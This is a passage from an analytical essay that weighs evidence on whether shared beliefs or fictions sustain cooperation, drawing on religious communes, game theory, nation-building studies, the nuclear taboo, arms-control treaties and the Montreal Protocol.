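Religion seems to have made demanding rules more effective, because rules that worked only by keeping out freeloaders should have helped secular communes too. Giving up tobacco is unpleasant whatever the reason. The anthropologist Roy Rappaport had argued that people cannot test the most sacred religious claims, which puts the rules based on them beyond ordinary dispute. Members who give up meat to make society more equal may notice after a few years that it is no more equal, but members who give it up to please God cannot check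 whether they have. The difference between religious and secular communes is some of the best evidence for the strong claim, although a belief that nobody can test is not necessarily false.

The communes are weaker evidence about causes, because nobody assigned their rules at random and a commune whose members are already devoted can demand more without driving them away. Most communes were also small enough for members to know one another, so we can learn little from their survival about cooperation between strangers.

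The advantage of religious communes does not appear everywhere, either. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) studied 454 modern American communes and found no significant direct effect of religion on survival after accounting for other differences. The number of residents, the commune's age and whether it owned its land did matter. Both studies can be right if strict rules, rather than religion itself, helped the earlier religious communes.

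### A small chance of meeting an honest trader

The best formal argument that irrationality helps cooperation doesn't involve a story. Suppose the two traders in the first table above know that they will deal exactly 1,000 times. If both are rational, they will cheat in the last deal because there are no later deals to protect. They will also cheat in the 999th, since being honest then won't change what happens in the last. The same reasoning applies to every earlier deal, back to the first. In experiments, though, people often cooperate for much of a game even when they know how long it will last.

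Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* how a small doubt can change this. Trader B thinks A is probably selfish, but sees a small chance *d* that A always plays tit for tat, starting honestly and then copying whatever B did last time.

Suppose *n* deals remain, and that a selfish partner would cheat in all of them. If B always cheats, he gets 5 and then 2 in each later deal from a tit-for-tat player, or 2*n* + 3 in all, and 2*n* from a selfish one. If B is honest until A cheats, he gets 4*n* from a tit-for-tat player and 2*n* − 2 from a selfish one. Honesty is the better of these two plans if

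4*nd* + (2*n* − 2)(1 − *d*) > (2*n* + 3)*d* + 2*n*(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *n* > 1/*d* + ½.

If the chance of tit for tat is one in ten, B should try honesty when at least 11 deals remain. If the chance is one in a hundred, at least 101 deals must remain.

If A is selfish, he now has a reason to imitate a tit-for-tat player. Such a player never cheats first, so cheating first would reveal that A is selfish, and both traders would cheat from then on. A would gain 1 immediately but lose 2 in every later deal that would otherwise have been honest. Both traders therefore stay honest until near the end, even if both are selfish.

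Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of deals in which anyone cheats has an upper limit, however long the game is. With the traders' payoffs and a one-in-ten chance of tit for tat, their formula limits cheating to the last 73 deals, so both traders are honest in at least the first 927 of the 1,000. This result excludes equilibria that are worse for both traders than another one. The limit is far from exact. Even if B were certain that A played tit for tat, the formula would allow cheating in the last ten deals, although B would have reason to cheat only in the last one.

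Even a slight doubt can sustain cooperation. A may be selfish, and B may know it, but if A is not sure that B knows, A will still pretend to play tit for tat and B will pretend to be fooled. They keep cooperating as long as A's selfishness is not common knowledge. Not every kind of doubt guarantees cooperation, however. If each trader thinks the other might enjoy being honest with an honest partner, the two may cooperate until near the end, but they may also cheat from the start.

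Some people do behave like the honest trader in this model. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory directly and found that it predicted behaviour well. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. For about a week, players began cheating earlier and earlier in the games, but then this trend stopped. Around 40 per cent of players kept cooperating even when it earned them a good deal less. If so many people are like this, a selfish player is right to allow for the chance of meeting one.

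The economist Robert Frank explained in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) why such people might exist. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating can be trustworthy even when nobody could catch her, and partners who recognise this will choose to deal with her. Guilt can change the traders' payoffs just as fear of a god or a fine would. Anger can work similarly, because it is dangerous to cheat someone who will take revenge whatever the consequences for herself. Both emotions work this way only if other people can recognise them. Frank and his colleagues found that after talking for half an hour, people could predict better than chance whether their partners would cheat in a prisoner's dilemma.

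This research makes a good case that cooperation benefits from people who don't always calculate their own advantage. But it gives Harari's claim little support, because a person who feels guilty about cheating, or keeps a promise at a loss, need not believe anything false. She can understand the payoffs as well as a selfish trader does and have different motives.

### How firmly people hold absurd beliefs

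In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than stories of mass delusion suggest. They judge what they hear by what they already believe and how much they trust the source, and most attempts at mass persuasion fail. Studies of Nazi radio broadcasts suggest that antisemitic propaganda worked mainly where antisemitism was already common. If Mercier is right, a ruler cannot unite a country around just any fiction he invents.

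Mercier also thinks that many people who accept absurd claims barely act on them. Believers in the Pizzagate conspiracy theory said that a Washington restaurant was holding children captive. One man went there with a gun, but others left bad reviews online, which is a strange response if they firmly believed the claim. Such people may be showing whose side they are on. If people can signal loyalty without firm belief, then irrational belief matters less than the strong claim requires.

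In *Religion as Make-Believe* (2023), the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen distinguishes factual belief from what he calls religious credence. A person's factual beliefs guide her wherever she is and change when she meets contrary evidence. Religious credence is closer to a child's game of pretend. It guides people mainly in certain settings, and they can keep it up while knowing how things are. Among the Vezo of Madagascar, for example, people were more likely to say that a dead man could still see and hear if they had been told a story about his tomb rather than one about his death in hospital.

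This would be a simpler explanation of how Newton could combine prophecy with physics than Harari's suggestion that people switch off the sceptical parts of their brains. It would also mean that many believers are not deluded, since they don't treat their religion as ordinary fact. But it cannot be true of all religious belief. The players who gave coins to distant believers were alone and had nobody to impress, and a person who dies for a promised paradise takes the promise seriously.

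People who take an absurd belief that seriously may suffer badly for it, even if their group gains. Harari remarks that no rabbit would have flown a plane into the World Trade Center in the hope of 72 virgin rabbits. The hijackers' belief may have helped their movement, but they died acting on it, while a member who doubted it could stay at home and still enjoy the movement's support. Benefit to the group therefore does not explain why anyone keeps such a belief. Signalling is a possible explanation, because the believer personally gains acceptance, but someone who professes the belief convincingly and ignores it when it becomes dangerous will usually do better still.

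### Who the signal keeps out

An absurd claim proves loyalty only as long as enough outsiders despise it. In Wernerfelt's model, contempt falls as more people make the claim, because fewer are left to look down on them. By the 1970s most American men wore their hair long, including many conservatives, so long hair no longer showed what a man thought. In a town where everybody is Catholic, nobody is ridiculed for professing that God is three persons in one. Two Catholics there who pay for a hospital together may have good reasons to trust each other, but those reasons don't include a willingness to endure ridicule.

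Mus and colleagues note that Mercier calls this strategy "burning bridges". A person who has said something that every other group finds stupid or offensive has nowhere else to go, so her own group can rely on her. The statement also makes it harder for her to deal with anyone else. Strict communes closed off members' alternatives more directly, by limiting contact with outsiders, which made it hard to build a life elsewhere.

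Tooby thinks coalitions evolved mainly to give their members more power in conflicts with non-members. He adds that people lose interest in a moral issue once everyone agrees about it, because the issue no longer makes their rivals look bad. This may be too cynical about moral issues, but it fits how loyalty signals work. Two tribes with different stories about the sun can each use their story to tell members from foreigners, but neither story gives anyone a reason to deal fairly with the other tribe.

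## National stories and the strangers they leave out

Nations have often united people who once regarded one another as foreigners. In 1800 a farmer in Brittany and a farmer in Provence usually shared no language, but in 1914 their descendants fought in the same army. Harari attributes this to a shared story. Nations are his best evidence for the middle claim, because they plainly have stories about themselves. But they also have schools, taxes and police, which might hold strangers together whatever those strangers believe.

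### The nation as an imagined community

*Imagined Communities* (1983), Benedict Anderson's best-known account of how national stories work, defines a nation as an imagined political community. Its members must imagine it because, even in the smallest nation, most of them will never meet. They picture it as governing itself within borders, with other nations beyond them. They also picture one another as comrades, however unequal they are in practice. Anderson thought this comradeship explained why so many people have been willing to die for their countries. One of his examples is the tomb of the Unknown Soldier, where people honour a compatriot without knowing who he was.

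Anderson did not use "imagined" to mean "false". He criticised the philosopher Ernest Gellner for treating the invention of nations as a kind of forgery, and pointed out that people have to imagine any community larger than a village. Nations resemble money in this respect, because a French nation exists if millions of people treat one another as French.

Nationalists usually believe more than that, however. They tend to think their nation is ancient, whereas Anderson dated the first nations to the end of the eighteenth century. The French scholar Ernest Renan said in an 1882 lecture that forgetting, and even historical error, was essential to creating a nation. The French, he argued, had to forget the massacres that made France one country. If Renan was right, nations support the strong claim as well as the middle one.

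Anderson explained the spread of national feeling mainly by what he called print-capitalism. Once printers had sold as many books as they could to the few people who read Latin, they looked for bigger markets in everyday languages. Printing in every dialect was unprofitable, so they chose a standard form of each language. People who could barely understand each other's speech could now read the same page. Newspaper readers also knew that thousands of strangers were reading the same paper that morning, and saw some of them doing so in the street. This is close to the common knowledge that the hunters lacked when a messenger visited their camps one by one.

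Once the first nations existed, people elsewhere could copy the idea. Colonial governments unintentionally helped, since their censuses sorted people into groups and their maps gave future nationalists a territory to claim.

Schools and armies reached people who did not read newspapers. The historian Eugen Weber described this process in *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976). According to official figures from 1863, about a quarter of the French population lived in districts where nobody spoke French. Over the next fifty years, through compulsory schooling, military service, roads and railways, country people learned French and came to believe they belonged to France. Some teachers punished children for speaking Breton or Occitan. To spread the story this way, the state must already have had considerable power.

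### War and taxes before the nation

The sociologist Charles Tilly thought that power came from war. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), he argued that the rulers who built European states were more like racketeers than agents of a society with shared norms. A ruler who wanted to beat his neighbours needed soldiers, and to pay them he had to disarm rivals at home and employ officials to collect taxes. His subjects got protection in return, though often from dangers he had created himself. A ruler who taxed well could afford a bigger army, conquer more land and tax that too. Labaree (2021), in *The State as Organized Crime*, adds that these rulers were trying to win wars and built the modern state as an unplanned by-product.

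The dates support Tilly, who drew his argument mainly from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, well before the first nations appeared on Anderson's account. European rulers therefore raised taxes and armies for generations from subjects who did not think of themselves as a nation. Harari could reply that these subjects believed in the divine right of kings, and many did. But a peasant who thought the king was a fraud still had to pay his taxes, because he rightly expected soldiers to take his cow if he refused.

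But coercion is expensive and can provoke resistance. When the French revolutionary government ordered a levy of 300,000 men in 1793, much of the Vendée, in western France, revolted. Conscripts need less guarding if they think of the war as their own. A national story may therefore make a state cheaper to run even if it did not create the state. To find out how much difference the story makes, researchers need to compare people who live under the same government but have had different exposure to the story.

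### Football victories in Africa

Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante (2020), in *Building Nations through Shared Experiences*, found such people by combining football results with Afrobarometer, a large survey of African public opinion. Because interviews were often under way when a national team played, the researchers could compare people interviewed in the fifteen days before an official match with people in the same country interviewed in the fifteen days after. A government can hardly build schools or reform its police in that time, so any sudden change in attitudes is unlikely to come from the state.

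*Correction to "Building Nations through Shared Experiences"* (Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante, 2024) gives revised estimates, published after others pointed out errors in the data. The table shows the changes after a victory, with approximate 95 per cent intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| Share of people who | Change after a victory (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Identify with their ethnic group more than their nation | −4.2 (−7.7 to −0.7) |
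| Trust their fellow citizens | +7.2 (+3.1 to +11.3) |
| Trust people of other ethnic groups | +14.0 (+6.2 to +21.8) |
| Would like neighbours from other ethnic groups | +10.2 (+4.3 to +16.1) |
| Would dislike foreign neighbours | +1.9 (−1.6 to +5.4) |

Ethnic identification fell by 29 per cent, from roughly 14 per cent of people to 10 per cent. Trust between ethnic groups rose by 30 per cent. Victories over traditional rivals had a larger effect than other victories, and victories in friendly matches had no clear effect.

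The researchers also compared countries that narrowly qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations with countries that narrowly missed it. Those that qualified had about 8 per cent fewer violent incidents over the next 25 weeks, though the estimate is compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a 14 per cent reduction. The reduction was about as large in the second three months as in the first.

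The survey's main weakness is that researchers interviewed different people before and after each match. Those interviewed after a victory were about 17 percentage points more likely to live in the countryside. The researchers controlled for such differences, but there may be others they did not measure. Since the correction, it is also less clear that winning matters. Ethnic identification fell by an estimated 4.6 points after wins, 2.6 after draws and 1.6 after defeats, and the differences between these estimates could be due to chance. Perhaps following the team together matters as much as the result.

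Either way, nobody had to believe anything false, because the team really had won and everyone knew the whole country had heard about it. The study is good evidence that a shared national experience can make people trust strangers from other ethnic groups, at least for a few weeks, but it doesn't support the strong claim.

### Schools in Kenya and Tanzania, and radio in Rwanda

Miguel (2004), in *Tribe or Nation?*, looked for longer-lasting effects in two nearby rural districts, one in western Kenya and the other in western Tanzania. The districts had similar geography and ethnic mixes but were separated by a colonial border. After independence, Tanzania's government promoted Swahili as a common language, taught a national identity in schools and replaced tribal chiefs with elected village councils. Kenya's government did much less of this, and its politicians competed largely for the support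 of their own ethnic groups.

Within each district, Miguel compared ethnically mixed communities with communities where nearly everyone belonged to one group. In the Kenyan district, communities with an average degree of mixing had 25 per cent less money per primary school pupil than uniform ones. In the Tanzanian district, the difference was close to zero. Miguel found the same pattern in school buildings and the upkeep of wells.

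Parents in Kenya paid for much of this themselves, so each family would gain by letting others pay. Miguel's related work with Mary Kay Gugerty suggests that parents found it hard to shame families from other ethnic groups into contributing. A national identity might help by making it acceptable for neighbours from different groups to criticise one another, as Turkana age-mates do.

However, Miguel compared only two districts and did not follow them over time, so any other difference between the two countries could explain the result. Tanzania also did more than promote a national story. Village councils changed who made decisions, and in the 1970s the government moved millions of people into planned villages, many by force. Carlitz and colleagues (2025) note in *State Building in a Diverse Society* that governments need a capable state to carry out such measures, so Tilly could count Tanzania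 as evidence for his side.

In Rwanda, government soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least half a million people in 1994, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The government that took power afterwards outlawed official ethnic categories and used the radio to tell people that they were all Rwandans. In *Erasing Ethnicity?*, Blouin and Mukand (2019) compared villagers who had been within reach of the broadcasts with villagers in places where hills blocked the signal. In experiments, those who had been within reach paid less attention to ethnicity, trusted people from the other group more and were more willing to meet them face to face.

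Everyone in this study lived under the same laws, so it separates the effect of the story from that of the state better than the comparison of Kenya with Tanzania. But hills that block radio signals can also make it harder to reach roads and markets, where people from different groups meet. Rwandans also have reason to be careful about what they reveal, since the government prosecutes people for stirring up ethnic division. Blouin and Mukand guarded against this by observing behaviour instead of relying on what people said, though cautious people can also be careful about how they act.

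Of these cases, Rwanda best supports the strong claim, because its official history is simplified. It puts most of the blame for ethnic division on colonial rulers and plays down earlier inequalities. People who heard it trusted one another more. Nobody has tested whether a more accurate history with the same message, that Rwandans now belong together, would have worked less well.

Radio had the opposite effect a few years earlier. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott used differences in reception to study a station that had urged its listeners to kill Tutsi. He attributed about a tenth of the participation in the genocide to its broadcasts. Harari uses "cooperation" neutrally, so the term also covers how the killers acted together.

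### Compatriots and foreigners in 42 countries

The football victories made people trust other ethnic groups within their country, but did not noticeably change how they felt about having foreigners as neighbours. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) measured how people treat foreigners when cooperation requires a sacrifice. Parochialism means cooperating more with one's own group than with outsiders.

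The researchers had 18,411 people each make twelve choices online. For each choice, a player had ten units and could give any number of them to a partner, who received double that number. Each unit was worth two and a half minutes' pay at the average wage in the player's country. The partner faced the same choice, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the two traders. Some partners were from the player's own country, some were from another country, and the rest were of unknown nationality.

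People gave more to compatriots in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically reliable in 39. The difference was largest in Venezuela and smallest in Peru, but it varied little overall and was not clearly related to the rule of law or to how religious a country was. It was just as large when players knew their choices would stay private, so concern for reputation does not explain it. Players also correctly expected more from compatriots.

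The preference for compatriots was small, at 0.22 standard deviations. If gifts followed a bell curve, a random gift to a compatriot would be larger than a random gift to anyone else about 56 per cent of the time. Players gave away 41 per cent of their units on average, so they were fairly generous even to foreigners, with whom they shared no national story. Romano and colleagues found that players were favouring compatriots rather than trying to harm foreigners, although the game gave them no way to harm anyone. Most players were dividing imaginary money, but paying some players in Brazil, India and Poland real money made no clear difference.

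### A pot for the neighbours and a pot for the world

People who feel that they belong to the world as a whole may be readier to make sacrifices for it. Nancy Buchan and her colleagues tested this with a nested public-goods game. In an ordinary public-goods game, players choose how much to pay into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally among them. The nested version has a small pot for a local group and a larger one for several groups together.

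About 200 people in each of six countries (the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran) received ten tokens. They could keep them, put them into a local pot shared by four people from the same area, or put them into a world pot shared by those four and eight people from two other countries. The experimenters doubled the local pot and tripled the world pot. A single token therefore had these effects:

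| Where the token goes | The player gets | Three local people get in total | Eight foreigners get in total | Everyone gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player keeps it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Local pot | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 2 |
| World pot | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 3 |

If everybody keeps their tokens, each player ends with 10. If everybody pays into the local pot, each ends with 20, and if everybody pays into the world pot, each ends with 30. But a selfish player will keep everything, and a player who cares only about local people will choose the local pot. Moving one token from the local pot to the world pot takes 1 from the local group and gives 2 to foreigners.

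*Globalization and human cooperation* (2009) reported that people in more globalised countries tended to give more to the world pot. *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation* (Buchan, Brewer and colleagues, 2011) then compared players' contributions with how attached they said they felt to their local community, their nation and the world. Those who identified most with the world put 1.77 more tokens into the world pot than those who identified least, after allowing for the other two attachments (95 per cent interval 0.99 to 2.55). Attachment to the nation made no reliable difference, even in a version of the game where the large pot was for people from the player's own country.

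Players who identified with the world also expected others to give more, and this expectation accounted for about 40 per cent of the link between their identity and their giving. They often overestimated contributions to the world pot, and their guesses were less accurate than other players'. This modestly supports the strong claim, since people with a mistaken belief cooperated more. Unlike most mistaken beliefs, though, this one would become more accurate if more people held it.

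The experiment does not show that a story about humanity would make people generous, because generous people may be more likely to say they identify with the world. The researchers also did not name the foreign countries, so an Iranian player did not know whether the money would go to Americans.

### Whether a story can include everyone

Harari hopes that people can widen their loyalties. In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), he points out that people are already loyal to their families, professions and nations at the same time, and asks why they could not add humankind to the list. He also argues that liberalism has no obvious answers to the biggest problems people now face, and that people need to "craft a completely new story".

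In *Yuval Harari* (2018), the writer Jeremy Lent replied that many such stories already exist. He mentions Kate Raworth's economics, the idea of an ecological civilisation, and the Earth Charter, a statement of ethical principles that more than 6,000 organisations have endorsed. He thinks people seldom hear these stories because the large corporations that dominate the media give them no platform.

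Lent is right that a story nobody has heard cannot bring people together, but wide publicity may not be enough. An organisation gives up very little by endorsing a charter, so its endorsement does not show that its members would make sacrifices for people abroad. Christianity, Islam and communism all offered membership to everyone and reached enormous audiences, yet followers of each still fought among themselves. The wars of 1978 and 1979 between Vietnam, Cambodia and China led Anderson to write his book. All three had revolutionary Marxist governments, and he noted that they hardly tried to justify the fighting in Marxist terms.

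Anderson also observed that no nation expects to include all of humanity, whereas Christians could once hope for a wholly Christian planet. A story about humanity would have no outsiders to compete with, and it could not use their contempt to test loyalty. This may be a disadvantage, since football victories united people most when they came against rivals. But rivalry need not bring hostility, and the victories did not make people noticeably more hostile to foreigners. The players who identified with the world gave more even without outsiders to unite against.

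Their choices also support Harari's idea that people can add a loyalty without giving up the others. Players who identified more with the world gave more to the local and national pots too. But Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani (2025) found in *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* that loyalties still compete when people have a limited amount to give. They put people into groups of six, each divided into two local groups of three. In each of twenty rounds, each player had one coin to keep or invest. If at least four of the six invested in the large group, all six received 2 coins. In some games, players could instead invest in their local group, whose three members received 2 coins each if at least two of them invested in it.

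Without the local option, players invested in the large group 68.1 per cent of the time, and it reached its target in 71.4 per cent of rounds. With the local option, those figures fell to 44.7 and 43.2 per cent. Players kept their coins about as often in both cases, so they were cooperating with fewer people rather than being more selfish.

The players' sense of belonging to each group influenced where they invested, but it also changed with how well the group did. Successful cooperation in a large group may therefore lead people to identify with it, as well as result from their identifying with it. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran games in which everyone received 2.5 coins instead of 2 when the large group reached its target. This raised investment in the large group from 44.7 to 60.7 per cent, with no change to what the players had heard about the groups. Governments can also change one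 another's payoffs by making treaties, without waiting for their citizens to feel loyal to humanity.

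## Nuclear weapons and the ozone layer: cooperation between rival states

Rival governments have no common nation to appeal to, and no police force can make them keep their promises. Yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A shared story might explain this restraint, but so might shared facts, self-interest, inspections or penalties.

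### Why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945

The usual explanation for nuclear restraint is deterrence. A country that fires nuclear weapons at another nuclear power can expect nuclear retaliation, and this threat changes the payoffs as a fine does. Deterrence requires only the true belief that the other side has missiles.

Tannenwald (1999) argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* that deterrence cannot fully explain why no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945. The United States did not use them in Korea, when the Soviet Union could do little to threaten it, or later in Vietnam. The Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. Britain did not use them in the Falklands War, which Argentina started even though only Britain had nuclear weapons, perhaps because Argentina expected Britain not to use them.

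Tannenwald's explanation is a taboo, the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong and simply not done. She looked for its effects in what American leaders said when they could have used the bomb without fear of nuclear retaliation. In 1945 the few officials with doubts had to justify them, and most of the public approved of bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Five years later, in Korea, top American commanders had military reasons for holding back. They had few bombs to spare, saw few good targets, and feared that an indecisive attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. But a State Department officer also warned that even if atomic bombs achieved only what ordinary ones could, "the effect on world opinion will be vastly different". When President Truman let slip that he was considering the bomb, the British prime minister hurried to Washington. American leaders gave little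 serious thought to using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and by the 1991 Gulf War they largely took it for granted that they would not.

The Korean case is ambiguous, since military reasons alone might have been enough to keep the United States from using nuclear weapons. Worrying about world opinion is also a way of weighing consequences. Tannenwald accepts this, and says a taboo can work on leaders who don't share it, because they expect other people to react badly. The risk of that reaction existed only because many people believed the bomb was different from other weapons.

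Death tolls alone do not explain the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) gives a death toll of 80,000 to 100,000 for the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945, against 70,000 to 80,000 killed immediately at Hiroshima. People had to create the distinction, and in the 1950s the American government tried to stop others from doing so. Its secretary of state thought that small nuclear weapons would inevitably become ordinary ones.

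Tannenwald traces the taboo to several sources. Truman put the bombs under civilian control, and in 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" as a separate category. Protest movements campaigned against the bomb, and in 1950 some 500 million people signed a petition to ban it. A communist-led organisation had started the petition, and it suited the Soviet Union, which was then building its own bombs. Each year in which no state used nuclear weapons also made using them look more like a breach of custom.

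The nuclear taboo is inter-subjective in Harari's sense, and leaders began to speak of it in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any tradition of restraint. It supports the middle claim better than money does, because people had to learn a moral distinction as well as predict one another's behaviour. It supports the strong claim much less, because the petition's signatories were right about what atomic bombs do to cities, even if the Soviet government was insincere.

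### Whether the public shares the taboo

If people find nuclear use unthinkable, they should reject it even when it would work better than the alternative. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested this in *Atomic Aversion* by giving Americans an invented news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear weapon. The United States could attack it with nuclear or conventional missiles, and either would kill about 1,000 civilians. About 19 per cent of participants preferred the nuclear attack when both options had a 90 per cent chance of success, and about half did when the conventional attack had only a 45 per cent chance. Most people therefore avoided nuclear weapons when the odds were equal, but many gave up this preference when a nuclear attack was more likely to succeed.

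Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, gave participants a version of Truman's choice. In their scenario, Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war. The president could then send troops to Tehran, 20,000 of whom would probably die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender (Stanford News, 2017). Sagan said at Harvard that 60 per cent of participants supported the bombing when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and almost 60 per cent when it would kill two million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

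People find it easier to support a president's decision than to make the same choice themselves. When asked which option they preferred, about 56 per cent of participants chose a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 people over an invasion, and 48 per cent did so when the attack would kill two million. In another version, the Air Force would kill 100,000 civilians with conventional bombs, and 67 per cent preferred that to an invasion. The small difference of 11 points between the nuclear and conventional attacks that would kill 100,000 people is the study's best measure of a specifically nuclear taboo.

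Later experiments, described by Lawfare, asked people in the United States and India about nuclear use by other countries as well as their own. Support was no lower when an allied or partner country used the weapons, and between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use even by a foreign country. These results contradict the prediction of a 1950 American strategy paper, quoted by Schwartz (2024), that people abroad would condemn a nuclear attack more than Americans would. They also cast some doubt on how much a president today would have to fear foreign opinion. But none of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, whereas the British in 1950 could worry about a wider war that might reach them.

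Other surveys suggest that people do hold a norm against using nuclear weapons but don't always think of it. Research by Charli Carpenter's laboratory, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Nuclear Taboo*, finds that a steady 83 per cent of Americans since 2017 have considered nuclear use illegal. Their support for nuclear use falls when researchers tell them about the law or remind them of the effects. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, a campaign group's account of two further experiments, also reports less support among people who learn what the weapons do.

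Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the surveys' invented scenarios lack real political stakes. Ordinary citizens also don't decide on nuclear attacks, and officials may not follow public opinion. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) summarises an experiment in which public opinion influenced British government officials but had no significant effect on American officials or British members of parliament. The surveys therefore weaken the idea that voters would punish a president for using the bomb. Private records are much better evidence of whether presidents themselves feel bound by the taboo.

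### Inspections and counting rules

The taboo did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Each government feared falling behind if it alone stopped, and might have gained an advantage if only the other did. As with the traders, repeated dealings made restraint possible, as long as each side could detect cheating before it mattered.

The first agreements, in 1972, limited things that each government could count by satellite, such as missile silos and submarine launch tubes. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and small mobile missiles were easy to hide.

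In 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. For the first time, the two countries let each other's inspectors into sensitive military sites. The inspectors watched crews destroy missiles, and some were stationed permanently outside a missile factory in each country. By 1991 the two sides had eliminated 2,692 missiles. Inspection also helped an honest government, which could answer a false accusation by letting inspectors in.

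Counting rules, by contrast, settled what would count as a violation. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, inspectors could check the number of warheads on a missile they picked. But the treaty counted every heavy bomber as carrying one warhead, although some American bombers could carry twenty cruise missiles. Both governments knew the figure was wrong. They accepted it because bombers normally had no nuclear weapons on board, and a simple rule spared them an argument about how many to assume. This fiction helped rivals cooperate without anyone believing it, whereas the strong claim requires people to believe the fictions they share.

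New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 warheads each on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Verification failed before the limits did. According to Fortune (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits. It objected to American inspections while the United States and its allies were seeking its defeat in Ukraine.

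The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Arms Control Association, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*), leaving the two largest arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China*). Russia had offered to keep the limits for another year. The Star reports that President Trump refused because he wanted a better agreement that included China (2026, *Trump balks at nuclear limit extension, calls for new US-China-Russia deal*). There was reportedly a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

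On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev had first agreed on those words in 1985, and the five recognised nuclear powers repeated them in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The three presidents also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits. It also reports that Xi and a Russian official recalled the countries' alliance in the Second World War. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three governments thus shared a slogan and a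 history they could appeal to, but they had not agreed to any numerical limits.

In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) proposes that three countries each pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers as long as the other two do.

| Country | Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 659 | September 2022 |
| Russia | 540 | September 2022 |
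| China | about 492 | 2025 |
| China, if it loaded every launcher | about 642 | 2025 |

Under the pledge, nobody would have to dismantle anything, and governments can count missiles and bombers by satellite, without inspectors. Russia already says it will keep to the old limits if the United States does, but Washington has never formally answered. Lewis sees the pledge as a way to buy time for talks. He admits that it would not cap warheads, so China could still catch up by putting more on each missile. The proposal depends on each government knowing what the others have and not wanting to be the first to start a race, but it doesn't require them to trust one another's motives.

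### How governments agreed to protect the ozone layer

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and safe gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy it. The gases drift upwards unchanged until sunlight breaks them apart high in the atmosphere, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but European countries with large CFC producers resisted international limits. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that did not require any cuts in CFCs.

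Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Nobody was yet sure why. The theory that CFCs were responsible had good support but no proof when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, under which industrial countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Two weeks later, scientists who had flown instruments through the ozone hole announced strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was the cause.

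Industry's interests were changing too. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It knew of possible substitutes, but they were more expensive, so customers had little reason to buy them while CFCs were legal. In 1986 DuPont publicly supported international limits, which would create a market for substitutes and bind its European competitors as well. In 1988, after a panel of scientists found ozone losses far from Antarctica, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

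The Protocol also discouraged countries from staying out. Members could not import CFCs from non-members. Later, they also could not export CFCs to non-members or import products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. South Korea, which exported such goods, joined in 1992.

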